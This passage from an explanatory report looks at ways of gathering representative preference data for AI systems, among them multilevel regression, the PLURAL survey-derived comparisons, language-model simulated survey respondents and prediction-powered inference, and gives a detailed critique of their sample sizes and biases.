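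The bias comes from assuming that all the countries' offsets are drawn from one distribution. *Synthetic Area Weighting for Measuring Public Opinion in Small Areas* (2021) points out that this assumption only needs to hold after accounting for measured differences between areas. If the 80% country is unusual because it is very religious, and the regression includes religiosity, the method pulls it towards other religious countries instead of its neighbours. The regression can't adjust for differences that nobody measured. For example, a religious minority without its own cell gets the prediction for everybody of the same age, sex and education. Low-rank reward models treat people whose preferences fall outside their shared directions in much the same way.

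More respondents eventually solve the problem for any group that has its own cell, because pooling's pull on the group's estimate shrinks to zero as the sample grows, as *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (2017) explains. But this requires collecting the answers that pooling was supposed to replace.

Like ordinary reweighting, MRP can't fix selection bias within cells. Some methods for non-random samples are doubly robust, meaning they remain correct if either the model of people's answers or the model of who takes part is right. According to *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, nobody has shown that MRP has this property.

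### Turning survey answers into comparisons

Social scientists have already asked people in many countries about their values, so a developer could reuse those answers. *PLURAL*, published in July 2026 by researchers at Cornell University, reuses answers from the Integrated Values Survey. The researchers sampled 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. They kept the 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live, such as whether children should be obedient, and dropped 18 groups about facts or personal habits, such as whether elections are fair.

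For each person and each group of questions, a language model then used the person's demographic details and survey answers to generate five situations in which such a person might ask a chatbot for advice. Each situation came with one response that fits the person's answers and one that goes against them. A second prompt expanded both responses into the style of a chatbot. This procedure should give 2,000 × 41 × 5 = 410,000 comparisons, fewer than the roughly 500,000 that *PLURAL* reports.

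Each country's comparisons still come from only 100 people, so any one survey question has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Writing 50 situations per answer instead of five wouldn't reduce that margin. The researchers chose 100 because simulated samples of that size closely matched the demographics of every country, which is a much weaker requirement than measuring opinion precisely.

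This shortage is easy to fix because the other respondents are already in the survey. Using all 156,658 people would reduce the margin to about 2.4 points in an average country. At 205 comparisons per person, they would yield about 32 million comparisons. This is well within the range that *Position* calls necessary, but the number of people would be the same as in the original survey.

#### What the checks show

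The researchers tested whether the comparisons preserve differences between countries by training a classifier to predict which of five countries a person came from. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifier was right 89.4% of the time using the original survey answers and 78.0% using the comparisons, so the comparisons preserved most of the national differences. However, the language model was given the demographic details when it wrote the responses, so some of the 78.0% accuracy could come from what it had learned to associate with Japanese or Brazilian people.

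To check the variation within countries, the researchers measured how far apart people were in each dataset. The two distributions differed by only about 5% of the average distance. But they had first divided each distance by the average for its dataset, so this check would miss a uniform shrinking of the differences between people.

They then trained a separate copy of a small Llama model on each of five countries' comparisons. A language model scored each copy's answers on nine cultural dimensions, and the researchers compared these scores with the country's scores in GLOBE, an older study of middle managers. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced the error by at most 6.3%. For India, training on data that the same pipeline generated from invented personas reduced the error by 7.0%,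 compared with 18.1% for an equal amount of *PLURAL* data, which was based on survey respondents. The survey answers therefore added information that the language model didn't supply by itself.

Finally, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged which of two responses was more typical of their country's values, without knowing which model had written each. They favoured the *PLURAL* model over the original with an estimated probability of 66%, although the result for Brazil alone, 58%, wasn't statistically significant. Against a model trained on Community Alignment, the probability was 57%, which wasn't significant either. The response most typical of a country's values may not be the one most people there want from a chatbot.

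The 2,000 survey respondents never saw the responses labelled as their preferred ones, so none of these tests shows whether they would have chosen them. Someone who tells an interviewer that children should be obedient may still want a chatbot to suggest a compromise with a teenager. A developer could test this by asking a few hundred new people the survey questions, generating labelled comparisons from their answers, and checking whether their own choices match the labels.

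Training also lost much of the dataset's diversity. The five trained models kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles. Training on the preferred responses alone kept 30%.

### Simulated respondents on their own

A developer could skip the survey and ask a language model to answer as, for example, a 40-year-old woman from Nigeria. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested this approach against the answers of real World Values Survey respondents. Each model read a description of about 60 words, covering a person's age, sex, country, religion and general values, and predicted that person's answer to one of six questions. The test covered 10,000 predictions in 12 countries.

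The most accurate model, which Ziaei had trained on other questions from the same survey, predicted a person's exact answer 57.9% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time, and guessing the most common answer in the person's country 63.2%. A developer who knew each country's most common answers would therefore have done better without a language model.

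The models' predicted answers also varied too little from person to person. The table gives their standard deviation divided by that of the real answers at three stages of training. A value of 1 means the predicted answers vary as much as the real ones.

| Stage of training | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training only (Llama 3.1 70B) | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After training on example answers (Tulu 3) | 0.81 | 0.43 |
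| After further training, including on survey answers | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The gap between Western and other countries therefore appeared when the model was trained to behave like an assistant. In the final model, the ratio was at least 0.70 in every Western country but only 0.11 in Nigeria. Asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, the model answered "never" for all 1,544 people. Kenyans' real answers averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

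A model that gives the single most likely answer for each description inevitably loses some of the spread in people's answers, because people who fit the same description disagree. Ziaei estimates that an ideal predictor of this kind would keep about 31% of the spread on average. The model kept less than that for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya. Drawing answers at random from the model's own probabilities raised the overall ratio only from 0.50 to 0.51. The study covers only six questions, all asked in English, so the exact ratios may not apply elsewhere.

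Evidence from more countries suggests that the average answers are also less accurate for poorer populations. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared nine open models with survey answers from 59 countries. The models simulated people in wealthier countries more accurately, though the standard deviation of accuracy between countries was only 3% to 5.5% of the average. Most of these models are several generations old. Showing a model the same group's real answers to three related questions often made it more accurate and reduced the differences in accuracy between countries, but collecting those answers still requires a survey.

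Model-generated answers err in a fairly consistent direction. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that a model asked to answer as a typical person gave answers like those of Catholic Europe. Naming a country moved the answers towards that country's, but not far enough. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) found that models were also less accurate for Reddit communities with fewer subscribers. It asked 17 models which of about four comments a given community would like best, and the best model was right 40% of the time.

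Models can simulate a person's answers more accurately when they have more information about that person. Ziaei cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers built simulated people from two-hour interviews. The simulations reproduced the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But this method requires interviewing each person, so it can't replace annotators whom researchers haven't reached.

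### Correcting predictions with human answers

Prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, uses a model's predictions without trusting them. Suppose a developer has descriptions of 100,000 adults who represent a country, and a model predicts that 58% would choose response A. The developer picks 500 of them at random and asks them. Of these 500, 44% choose A, but the model had predicted 57%. Its predictions for them were 13 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 58% − 13 = 45%. In symbols, it is

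(1/N) · Σ fᵢ + (1/n) · Σ (hᵢ − fᵢ)

where fᵢ is the prediction for person i and hᵢ is that person's real answer. The first sum covers all N people and the second only the n who answered.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the model is, as long as the n people are a random sample and the model has not learned from their answers. If the predictions are too high by b on average, the first term is too high by b, but the second term averages −b over random samples and corrects the error.

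Better predictions make the estimate more precise. When N is very large, the estimate's variance is Var(hᵢ − fᵢ)/n instead of Var(hᵢ)/n. If the predictions correlate with people's answers at r and the developer scales them optimally, the effective sample size is multiplied by 1/(1 − r²).

| Correlation between predictions and answers | Increase in effective sample size | People needed to match 1,068 without predictions |
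|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 972 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 801 |
| 0.7 | 96% | 545 |
| 0.9 | 426% | 203 |

The saving is small unless the model predicts individuals well. If it makes the same prediction for everybody, as Ziaei's did on the question about wife-beating, the corrected estimate is the average of the human answers. A multilevel regression might save as many respondents as a language model at a much lower cost. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared users simulated by language models with simple predictions from demographics in a US survey and a 63-country survey, and the language models were no better at predicting individuals.

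#### A gain of 39%, and what it leaves out

In *Human-Residual Steering* (October 2026), Lyu, Do and Pergola report one of the larger gains on preference data. They train a small add-on to a language model that rates responses. The add-on adjusts the model's internal computations so that its predicted ratings are spread out like those of human annotators. They then estimate an average rating from the predictions for all items and human ratings for a random tenth of them.

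On two related datasets, this raised the effective sample size by 38% and 39% compared with using the human ratings alone. Without the add-on, the same model raised it by 2% on one dataset and lowered it by 40% on the other. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true average about 95% of the time in every case, even when bad predictions made the estimate less precise.

The 39% excludes the human ratings that Lyu and colleagues used to train the add-on, and the 40% of each test set that they used to calibrate the method. With a test set of 1,000 items, calibration would use 400 rated items and leave 600. A tenth of those is 60 items, and the predictions make 60 ratings as informative as 83. The method would save those 23 ratings but use 400 for calibration. A developer could reuse the calibration on a larger pool of similar items, but this would save ratings overall only if the human-only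 estimate needed more than about 1,400 rated items, and the threshold would be higher if we included the ratings used for training. The add-on also transferred poorly between datasets in preliminary tests, so a new country or topic might need new training data.

This reduces the number of items that need human ratings, but not the number of people needed to represent a population, because the target is the average rating by the dataset's existing annotators.

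Adding model predictions doesn't always improve an estimate. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) used the same kind of correction to estimate how the amount of hate speech differs between websites. With human labels for 300 comments and no model, the typical error was 5.23 percentage points. Three language models were tested separately, and adding their predictions changed the error to 4.84, 5.62 and 5.78, so two of the three made the estimate worse. Fitting a further model to predict the human labels from the language model's output reduced the error in all three cases, to between 4.66 and 4.81.

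In a country that existing datasets barely cover, the hard part is getting a random sample. If the 500 people in the example were volunteers from a website, their selection bias would carry over into the corrected estimate. If nobody in the country answers, there is no correction term, and the estimate depends on the simulation alone.
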